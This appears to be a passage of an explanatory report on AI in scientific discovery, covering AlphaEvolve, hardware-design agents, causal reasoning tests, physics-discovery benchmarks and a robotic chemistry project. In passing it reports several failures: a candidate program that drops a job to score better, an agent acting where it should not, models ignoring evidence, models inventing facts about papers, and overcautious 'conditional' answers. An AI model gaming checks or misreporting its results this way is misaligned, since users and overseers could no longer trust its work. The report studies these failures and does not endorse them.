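AlphaEvolve needs no training on the problem it is set, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. It uses a language model that can already write code. A person supplies instructions, a working starting program and an evaluator, a program that runs and scores each candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows. The system prompts the language model with earlier programs picked from a database, and the model proposes a change to the code. The system then compiles and scores the new program,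 and adds it to the database only if it works and ranks near the top.

If the system kept only the highest-scoring program, every later program would descend from the same idea. So it also keeps some variety, for instance by letting several groups of programs develop separately, like animals on different islands.

In a small invented example of the loop, a data centre has servers with 10 gigabytes of memory each, and six jobs arrive that need 4, 7, 5, 3, 6 and 5 gigabytes. The evaluator counts the servers a program uses and rejects any program that leaves out a job or overfills a server. The starting program puts each job on the newest server if it fits and otherwise opens another, so it uses five servers.

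In the first round, the language model proposes three changes:

- Program A checks the older servers for space before it opens a new one. It needs four servers.
- Program B sorts the jobs from largest to smallest and then follows the original rule. It also needs four.
- Program C leaves out the last job. It needs four as well, but the evaluator rejects it.

In the second round, the prompt contains programs A and B, and the model combines them. The new program sorts the jobs, checks the older servers first, and pairs 7 with 3, 6 with 4, and 5 with 5. This takes three servers, the fewest possible, because the jobs need 30 gigabytes in total.

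The winning program is a decades-old textbook method, and it might be useless in practice. Sorting requires knowing all the jobs in advance, but jobs in a real data centre arrive one by one. The evaluator could not detect this problem because it supplied the whole list at once. A program can also do well on one list by luck, so a better evaluator would use thousands of lists and hold some back for a final test.

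### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a language model. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method first to the blocks and then to the numbers within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

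AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this AlphaEvolve's most striking achievement. The method also works when the sixteen entries are themselves matrices, so the saving compounds. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method is applied at six levels, which multiplies the number of multiplications by (48/49)⁶, a reduction of about 12%. For large N, the total grows as N^2.792 instead of Strassen's N^2.807. The program may not run 12% faster, because it also has to do additions and move data.

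This result is much easier to check than a chip layout because anyone can expand the formulas and see whether they give the right product. Other researchers soon built on it, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives an equivalent method that doesn't use complex numbers. The *Lectures* also report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method on 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it attempted and improved on it for 14, so it fell short on two.

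AlphaEvolve's developers also reported three results from inside Google. A new rule for assigning jobs to servers recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, compared with the rule already in use. A new way of dividing up large matrices made one kernel, a small program for a basic operation on an AI chip, 23% faster on average than the version experts had tuned. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini language model by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but standard software independently found the same saving at a later design stage.

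Google measured these figures on its own systems, so outsiders cannot verify them, just as they cannot verify the TPU layouts. The figures are modest enough to be believable. For a company of Google's size, 0.7% of its computing capacity is worth a great deal of money.

### What has followed

Programmers outside Google have since written open-source versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. The Zarankiewicz study used OpenEvolve on an old combinatorics problem, which is to put as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden pattern, such as two rows that both have ones in the same two columns. Violations are easy to detect, so the problem suits automatic scoring. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two more 2026 systems, K-Search and KernelFoundry, that write kernels for graphics chips.

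Mathematicians often use AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for an answer, instead of asking it for the answer directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used it this way. Calls to a language model are expensive, but once the model has written a good search program, an ordinary computer can run it over millions of candidates.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies the same idea to a theoretical question. Mathematicians know that methods exist whose number of operations grows as about N^2.37, far more slowly than N^2.792, but they are only faster for impossibly large matrices. Proving a lower exponent means solving a difficult numerical optimisation problem. The researchers had written a program for this and let AlphaEvolve improve it. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on a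 graphics chip, starting from the best solution its parent program had found.

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so a tiny rounding error in a search like this could look like a record. The researchers ruled this out by converting the final solution to exact fractions and rechecking every condition, rounding each logarithm in the direction that made the condition harder to meet. AlphaEvolve improved a method that people had devised, and people also supplied the mathematics that turns its output into a proof.

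### Agents that write hardware descriptions

Engineers now describe most digital circuits in a language such as Verilog instead of drawing them, and software turns the text into logic gates. Language models should be good at writing Verilog because they write other code well. But a mistake in Verilog may show up only under a rare combination of inputs, and nobody can rewire a chip after it is made.

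*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) tested language models on a benchmark of Verilog problems. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved 59% of the problems meant for a single reply. On a harder set designed for agents, it solved 47% when it got all the files in one prompt and had to answer in one reply, but only 42% when it worked as an agent with a compiler and a simulator.

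Some of the failures came from the harness, which required the agent to find files and save its changes with typed commands. The team then gave the agent a fixed procedure: read every file, write a plan, edit, and check the result before finishing. That brought the score back to 48%, about the same as without tools. Adding more checking tools did not raise it further.

Under the basic set-up, the agent simulated its circuit in 27% of its correct attempts but only 8% of the incorrect ones. It may have run more simulations on easier problems, but the difference suggests it often didn't use a verifier that was available. The most common failure across all the models the team studied closely was that the agent finished normally but submitted a circuit that did the wrong thing. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher.

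Routine work in design software is easier for AI. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, 2026) tested open models on adding components, ports and connections in a replica of a commercial tool. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with its best settings, carried out 99% of the expected operations, but it also acted in four of the twenty cases where it should have done nothing. The engineers' requests largely specified what to build, so the task was closer to drafting than to design.

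In 2023, engineers at New York University designed a simple 8-bit processor, a type that dates from the 1970s, in conversation with GPT-4 and sent it to be manufactured. Around the same time, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a manufactured 32-bit processor that could run Linux. A specialised learning method, not a language model, had generated its circuit from examples of inputs and outputs. Neither project is evidence that an agent can take a modern processor from specification to factory on its own. The Verilog scores suggest that engineers would have had to find many mistakes in designs by early-2026 models.

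### New designs or new combinations?

The winning program in the server example combined two known tricks. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is when agents design machine-learning methods. The team chose six tasks, including recognising bird species, classifying the emotions in a text and forecasting the weather, and collected 327 published entries by human researchers.

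For each task, language models and human experts split the published methods into modules and listed the choices researchers had made for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. Suppose a method for recognising birds has four modules: how it prepares the image, which network it uses, how it trains that network and how it produces the final answer. If an agent copies a published method but averages the answers of several networks instead of using one, the distance is 1. A distance of 0 means the two designs match, though details such as numerical settings may differ.

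Six agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted each of the six tasks twice, once with a set of the published papers and once without. Each of the 72 runs had up to 24 hours on one graphics chip. Ten runs matched or beat the best human result, but eight of those were on the emotion task, and no agent did so on three of the tasks. Of the methods the agents designed, 45% exactly matched a published design, and another 28% differed from a published design in only one module.

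Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8% of the methods fell within the space of human designs. This is weak evidence that the agents lacked originality, because a method counted as outside that space only if its overall structure was different. If an agent invented a new kind of training that fitted into the training module, the team added it to the list of choices and counted the method as inside. A better measure of novelty is the share of individual choices that no published method had used, which was 4.7% overall and 12% in the best methods from the ten successful runs. The sample is small, and all ten methods also relied on the old technique of combining several predictions, but the results give no sign that the agents did best by copying.

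The agents seem to have worked mostly from memory. When they had the published papers, they opened about 5% of them. Access to the papers improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15. Agents with internet access searched for existing methods in 2 of 60 runs.

The study has no comparable figure for human engineers, so it is hard to say whether they do otherwise. The team built the space out of human methods, so they all fall inside it by definition. A fair comparison would order the human methods by publication date and measure how far each one was from everything before it. Another would give human researchers the same 24 hours and graphics chip. Most of them would probably start from a published method and change one or two things.

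Good engineering often combines old ideas. To build a stronger rival to AlphaChip, Cheng and colleagues took simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, and added a 1994 idea, periodically discarding the worst layouts and copying the best. Compared with the group's earlier version, the combination lowered the layouts' penalty score by up to 26% and used a quarter of the processors.

But people introduced every choice in Yang and colleagues' original lists over many years. The lists include what hundreds of researchers published and leave out failed attempts. The agents had only a day each, so it is unclear whether their 4.7% is low or high for that amount of time.

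## Planetary orbits and counterfactual inference

Engineers can score a stent by its strain or a program by its speed, and scientists can score a theory by how well it predicts. But a theory that predicts well may still be wrong about what causes what. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, so pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm.

In the early 1600s the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. His law also applies to cases that nobody has seen. For example, if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. Astronomers could not predict this from Kepler's ellipses, because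 the sun's mass does not appear in them.

In 2025 researchers trained a neural network on simulated orbits, and it predicted them almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. This is weak evidence about whether today's agents can discover physical laws, because they can write down equations and test them. In simulated worlds with altered laws of physics, the best agents now discover some of the laws, but most attempts still fail.

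### Three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of cause and effect, sorts questions into three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives examples of each:

- **Association.** How likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss as well? A shop can calculate this from its sales records. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x.
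- **Intervention.** What will happen to sales if the shop doubles the price? Old records alone cannot answer this, because customers may react to the change. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that somebody sets x.
- **Counterfactual.** Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

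Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true. Even a perfect drug trial cannot show how a particular patient who took the drug would have done without it.

Counterfactual answers come from a structural causal model. Such a model has observed variables, unmeasured background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. An equation for each observed variable gives its value in terms of its causes and the background variables. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

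Suppose a gardener gives a tomato plant X grams of fertiliser, and the plant grows Y centimetres taller than the average unfertilised plant:

Y = 2X + U

Here U stands for everything else, such as soil and light, and averages zero. One plant got 1 gram and grew 5 centimetres above the average. To find out how tall it would have been without fertiliser, we take three steps:

1. **Abduction** uses what happened to work out the background. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
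2. **Action** changes the cause and nothing else, so X becomes 0.
3. **Prediction** runs the equation again with the same background. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The average prediction for X = 0 is 0, because U averages zero. That is the best guess for a plant we know nothing about, but this plant had unusually good conditions and would still have had them at X = 0. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a what-if answer without proper abduction "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

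The answer is reliable only if the equation is right. Suppose U is spread symmetrically around zero, and each plant gets either 0 grams or 1. In a rival model, rich soil might help unfertilised plants but harm fertilised ones by giving them too many nutrients. Its equation is Y = U without fertiliser and Y = 2 − U with it. Both models predict the same average height and the same spread of heights for any trial that gives each plant one treatment. Yet for our plant the rival model gives U = −3, so without fertiliser it would have been 3 centimetres below the average instead of 3 above. The gardener would have to measure the soil to choose between the models.

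### What the orbit network learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network inside most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. It took in the planets' positions as a long sequence and predicted the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word.

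It did this extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems (1 is a perfect fit). Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

The team then examined the network's inductive bias. Anything that learns from a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. In Newton's mechanics, only a planet's state matters, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. So the team tested whether the network also went by the state:

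1. They made 100 small datasets, in each of which the answer was a simple function of the state.
2. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. They compared the copies' predictions for other orbits, to see whether orbits in similar states got similar answers.

Often they did not. The copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

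Next, the team trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different laws:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
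| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance r, and none contains both masses. When the team gave the true masses and distances to a simple statistical method, symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

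That comparison is a little unfair, because the network had to infer the masses from the positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not infer it this way. The team allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, which in principle left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both visibly moved. This time the formula was m₁ / eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

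An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why prediction was not enough. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves from millions of games, and the networks' top choice was nearly always a legal move. The networks often made mistakes when the team had them reconstruct the board, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Training on prediction rewards a network only for distinctions that change the next step, so a network can learn to continue an elliptical orbit without representing the force that produces it.

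### Does this apply to larger models?

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the strength at the other 440. In the prompt, the researchers called these numbers "outcomes" and didn't say they were forces.

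The three models' answers were mostly poor. All three could have recited Newton's law, but they failed to apply it. Anyone who recognised an inverse-square force could have calculated the missing values from a single known value. However, the test covered only five systems, used only models from 2025, and didn't let them run experiments.

Even for the small network, the failure depended on details of the set-up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the network did not represent space well. Vafa's team had cut each axis into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. It could hardly learn a force that depends on distance without learning which bins were close together.

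Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network ordinary coordinates, and they added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. They then let it see only the most recent positions. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends on the last two and the sun's pull:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

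Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. A network given only a few positions has no long stretch of the orbit to extend, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs came to represent the gravitational force instead.

Their test was easier in one respect, because every planet in their simplified data orbited the same sun. The third change also gave the model a hint, since the researchers knew what kind of law to expect. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that transformers cannot learn such a law, as some readers might have concluded from the original experiment. The original experiment does still show that near-perfect prediction does not prove that a model has found the law.

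### What-if questions for frontier models

If the equations are known, a computer can check a counterfactual answer exactly. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes a program that lists every background value that fits the observations, makes the change under each one and works out the possible results. An agent that can write code could do the same for the tomato plant in a few lines. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that, without such tools, abduction is hard for language models even in small examples when they also have to average over several possible backgrounds.

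Test scores can be misleading, though. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives results for CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions on which guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3%, or 52.1% with a moderate amount of reasoning, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48.6%. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 79.1%. It does no causal reasoning, so the questions must contain patterns that predict many of the answers. A good reasoner should still score well unless some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains errors. The lack of improvement over several generations of models is odd and may be due to a fault in the test.

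Some counterfactual questions have no definite answer because the facts given don't settle them. *CausalT5k* (2026) therefore allows "conditional" as an answer alongside "valid" and "invalid". *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time in a similar test of 100 items. It scored only 20% on claims it should have rejected, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. "Conditional" is sometimes the correct answer, but a model that nearly always gives it is little help to a scientist choosing an experiment.

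Real what-if questions rarely come with equations. For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. The questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers scored the reasoning. A language model split each reply into causal links and checked whether the reply supported each one. It also graded the reply against a list of requirements, such as sticking to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

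GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. On the causal links, GPT-5.5 scored 73 for science and technology but 57 for history and society, where causes are harder to establish. These scores measure the quality of an explanation more than its accuracy, since a clearly argued link can be false. The judge was GPT-5.4, from the same company as GPT-5.5, which is another reason to give its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 little weight.

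### Finding altered laws by experiment

Every frontier model's training text contains Newton's law, so a test of discovery has to use laws that are not in textbooks. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one such test, NewtonBench, which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Its makers altered known laws, and the agent has to choose experiments to recover the new equations. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models got about 30% of the complex tasks right, and about half as many when the measurements were slightly noisy. They object that such tests largely give the agent the relevant quantities, which scientists often have to discover for themselves.

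Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds of moving particles that offer fewer clues to their laws. In one, the force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. In each round, the agent places test particles, sets their speeds and charges, and chooses when to measure them. It can also use a program to fit the constants in a law it has proposed. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and a score of at least 9 out of 10 for the explanation, which a language model grades against an expert's rubric.

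| Model | Passed in one attempt | Passed within five | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 6.7 |

GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. The gap in single attempts is only about five out of 110, so it could be luck. But GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept getting better. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving at both. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then adjusted the constants.

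*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found the same split in real data. GPT-5.5 fitted the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere better than the reference formula did, but recovered only the trend in the hidden law. It found the complete law for how glass bends different colours of light, but predicted worse than the reference formula.

The agents in the DiscoverPhysics worlds did more than fit curves to data. Both leading models did worse when the program placed the particles at random, so their own choice of experiments helped. Most failures came from running too few experiments, as when an agent measured at too few moments to notice that a force changed over time. The jump in scores from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that these scores will soon be out of date.

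All these agents knew there was a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without telling them this. Its system, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and asks it to explore. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics is different. The agent has up to 100 turns to push, throw and carry things and build its own instruments, and then it writes a report. Another language model judges whether the report describes the law correctly and whether the experiments support it.

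GPT-6 Astra, the model that redesigned the stent, succeeded in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other eleven models, several of them small and cheap versions, never succeeded. Claude Opus 5 described the right law in 7 of its 42 runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence.

Some of the successful runs included good experiments. In one room, a red and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided and swapped back when they collided again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, since an exchange would leave both red and flipping would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping. In another room, a red ball began to move while the agent was holding a blue one. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned experiment so it could investigate, and discovered that any push or throw stopped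 a hidden force for a while. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with its plan.

More time did not help GPT-6 Astra, which still stopped after about 40 turns when it had 500 available. When the team told it to look for an altered law and added a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs. Without the option to build instruments, it succeeded in 2. The samples are small, but the failures despite the clue suggest that noticing something strange was not the only difficulty.

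False discoveries were common too. In the one room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of the models' reports, either for claiming a law that was not there or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before the push.

The success rates may understate what the models learned. In one report, a model correctly stated that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but the report failed because it did not establish how the attraction changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. A human physicist could publish the partial finding and continue the research. On the other hand, these worlds are small and tidy, and an agent can repeat an experiment at almost no cost, unlike a chemist with a real robotic laboratory.

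### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, would not count any of this as a step towards general AI. In Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he argued that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) followed the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that new knowledge consists of explanations, which people guess and then criticise. People can use data to refute a guess, but not to derive one. Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities as evidence comes in, can only choose among existing ideas or fine-tune them.

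Deutsch accepts that general AI is possible, because he thinks all thinking is computation, but he objects to building it by training a program to meet a testable objective. Chess programs have improved by narrowing their search to moves that lead towards a win. A thinking player could instead decide to aim for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. In his view, a search for explanations has no fixed objective, because objectives are themselves ideas that change during the search.

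*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) concludes that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, will never be capable of some kinds of extrapolation. The argument relies on Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. If the exponent in Newton's law were 2.1 instead of 2, the planets' ellipses would slowly rotate instead of repeating. But if the 2.19 in the orbit network's second formula were another number, the formula would explain just as little as it does now.

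In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to Deutsch that a program could generate random hypotheses, work out their consequences, compare them with the data and propose new tests. This is a fair answer to the claim that a program could never do it, but in practice hardly any random guesses would be worth testing. Language models guess much better because their training text contains centuries of human explanations. AlphaEvolve tests such guesses, but its evaluator is the kind of fixed objective that Deutsch rejects.

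LongChang comes closer to what he asks for, because the agents chose their own questions. When GPT-6 Astra tested the two colour theories against each other, it did on a very small scale what Popper recommended. It also changed its aim when the red ball moved unexpectedly. This is evidence against the claim that a program trained on objectives cannot guess and criticise at all.

However, models do this unreliably. Wiemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight scientific fields in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of recorded runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%, even when they reached correct answers.

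Deutsch could also reply that the model merely applied familiar ideas, attraction and exchange, in a new place. The experiments cannot settle that, because the designers of these worlds, some of them language models, described every hidden law in existing terms. Otherwise nobody could have graded the answers. An agent that finds such a law has discovered something about its world that nobody told it, but it may not have formed a new concept.

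A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before a great discovery, such as general relativity in 1915, and see whether it could make the discovery from the same evidence. There may not be enough text from that period to train a strong model, and physicists were already writing about parts of the theory. A person would also have to judge how good the model's explanation was, because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands but has no comparable way to check an explanation.

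## A chemical reaction found with a robotic laboratory

A chemist, unlike an agent in a simulated world, has to buy ingredients, mix them, wait, and work out what they have become. In October 2026, Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish company, gave an AI system a robotic laboratory and a loosely worded goal. The system proposed a new way to join two pieces of a drug-like molecule, and 31 days later experiments had shown that it worked. But the first round of experiments failed almost completely, and human chemists had to find out why.

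The system combined Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general language model, with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry platform. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes Maria as a combination of chemistry models that work as agents, a laboratory that they direct, and the data from its experiments. The company also says that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than GPT-6 Astra. If so, specialised AI may have done much of the chemistry. The partners credit the discovery to both systems together, so it is unclear how much Gemini could have done alone.

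### What the robots do

The laboratory runs reactions in plastic plates with 384 small wells, each holding a few millionths of a litre. Instruments then separate a well's contents by liquid chromatography and weigh the molecules by mass spectrometry. Molecule.one reported an output of 12,000 reactions a week in *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025). Working at this scale also saves material. *Researchers invent chemical reaction that could accelerate drug discovery* (2021) reports that a similar technique at the University of Michigan uses up to 100 times less starting material.

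Automating a laboratory is harder than it looks because people do many small tasks there without noticing. They deal with powder that sticks to the spoon, for example, and when separating two liquids they judge by eye where one ends and the other begins. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told the news site TechCrunch that automating one step of an ordinary laboratory just moves the bottleneck to the steps around it. His company therefore built its laboratory from scratch for AI models to use.

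### An open brief

The project began on 2 October. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's, gives the fullest account of the month's work. It says people guided the system lightly, much as a supervisor guides a graduate student. They asked for a valuable new reagent (a substance that brings about a reaction) and for a "one-pot" method, in which every step happens in the same vessel. One-pot methods are cheaper because nobody has to purify the product between steps.

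Within three days, the system had an idea and a detailed plan. It would remove a single nitrogen atom from the middle of a molecule, so that the carbon atoms on either side joined up:

R–NH–R′ → R–R′

Here R and R′ are the two pieces the chemist wants to connect. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, a notice on a trade site, lists amines, aldehydes and amination among its subjects, which suggests how the pieces were joined. Amines and aldehydes are cheap and come in thousands of varieties, and chemists can easily join an amine to an aldehyde through a nitrogen atom. Removing the nitrogen leaves a carbon–carbon bond, which is much harder to make directly. Drug designers, who usually make amide bonds, want carbon–carbon bonds because the body breaks them down less easily.

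The reports disagree about who chose this target. РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, a Ukrainian report, says that the researchers told the system to remove a nitrogen atom. IT之家 and UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* both attribute the choice to the system. Molecule.one also says that Gemini and Maria "conceived" the process. It is more likely that the system chose the target, since that account comes from more detailed reporting and agrees with the company's, although the company has an interest in crediting the system.

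### One success on the first plate

On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, each testing two starting compounds. Human chemists then adjusted the plan. The robots started work two days later, and Maria had analysed the results about a week after making the plan.

The reactions had produced some promising intermediates but had not removed the nitrogen. The chemists examined the products themselves and found the cause. Nearly all 384 experiments used the same two ingredients, which reacted badly with each other. According to the preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, neither the people nor the system had foreseen this.

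The mistake made the plate much less informative than its size suggests. If 384 experiments share a fault, most give the same result, and their other differences hardly matter. Mixing the two ingredients in one flask first might have revealed the problem in a day.

One experiment worked, and it did not contain the incompatible pair. The system had designed it, but people decided what to do next. They ran some confirming experiments by hand, then told Gemini and Maria to replace the troublesome ingredient and vary the other conditions. The system planned the new series, and 37 of its 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the robots ran the whole process in one vessel seven times, and it worked six times. Seven runs are too few to say how reliable the method is, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

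By 1 November, the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

### What was new

Chemists already knew how to delete a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Levin, a chemist at the University of Chicago, has described reagents called anomeric amides that do this to secondary amines, which are molecules with the R–NH–R′ pattern. The reagent supplies a second nitrogen atom, the two nitrogens leave as nitrogen gas, and the remaining pieces join together. Levin reported that the existing reagents worked only on some amines.

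The October project found a way to do the joining and the deletion in one vessel, with a cheaper reagent. Inc. Russia reports that the reagent costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. The preprint calls this kind of precise change to a molecule's skeleton a holy grail of organic chemistry, which is generous, because the project improved on something chemists could already do. But a cheap one-pot version could be more useful to a drug company than the original discovery, if it works on a larger scale.

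The team made 52 compounds with the method, and 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. These catalogues consist mostly of molecules that suppliers expect to be able to make to order, so the method can make some compounds that a drug company could not simply buy. The lack of an exact match is weak evidence that a compound is unusual, because moving one atom is enough to prevent a match. It also doesn't show whether any of the compounds would be a useful drug. Inc. Russia notes that the method is still untested in industry.

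### Errors in reading papers

The preprint also reports that the AI misread some of the papers it cited. IT之家 calls these errors hallucinations, and РБК-Україна says the models invented facts.

Such errors can waste a lot of laboratory time. When an agent writing a program gets a command wrong, the program fails within seconds and the agent tries another, but a chemistry agent that misremembers a paper may spend a week of laboratory time on a reaction that was never likely to work. An experiment also exposes the error only if its result depends on the false claim. It would not reveal, for example, that someone else had already made a compound the agent described as new. The researchers think that more computing would fix some of the system's weaknesses, but that the agents also need improvement.

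### How A-Lab misidentified its products

A laboratory can also report a success that did not happen. In 2023, Berkeley Lab in California announced A-Lab, which used robotic arms and machine learning to make inorganic materials, such as those in batteries. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind's new AI tool helped create more than 700 new materials* (2023) said that A-Lab could make materials "without the help of humans". A-Lab drew on a database that included predictions from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that had proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures. IT之家 reports that A-Lab made 36 of the 57 materials it set out to make.

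Other researchers then checked the evidence and concluded that the laboratory had failed to make any new materials, according to Chemistry World's *All Reactions and synthesis articles*.

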